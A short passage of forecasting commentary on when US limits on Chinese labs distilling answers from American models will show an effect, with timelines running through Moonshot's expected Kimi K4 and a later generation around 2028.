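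The effect of restricting access won't be clear until at least the second half of 2027. Labs can still train on answers they have already collected from US models, but these lose most of their value once a lab's own model is as good as the one that wrote them. If Chinese models lag by three to six months, answers collected in September 2026 should reach that point by about spring 2027, or somewhat later if progress slows. Labs then need several more months to train and test a new model. Anthropic may be able to say how many, because it tracked MiniMax's earlier campaign from data collection to the model's launch. Moonshot's Kimi K4 might arrive around the middle of 2027 and would be one of the first informative models, provided that Moonshot hasn't found another American model to distill from by then. The generation after that, which would show whether any shortfall lasts, is unlikely to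 appear before 2028.
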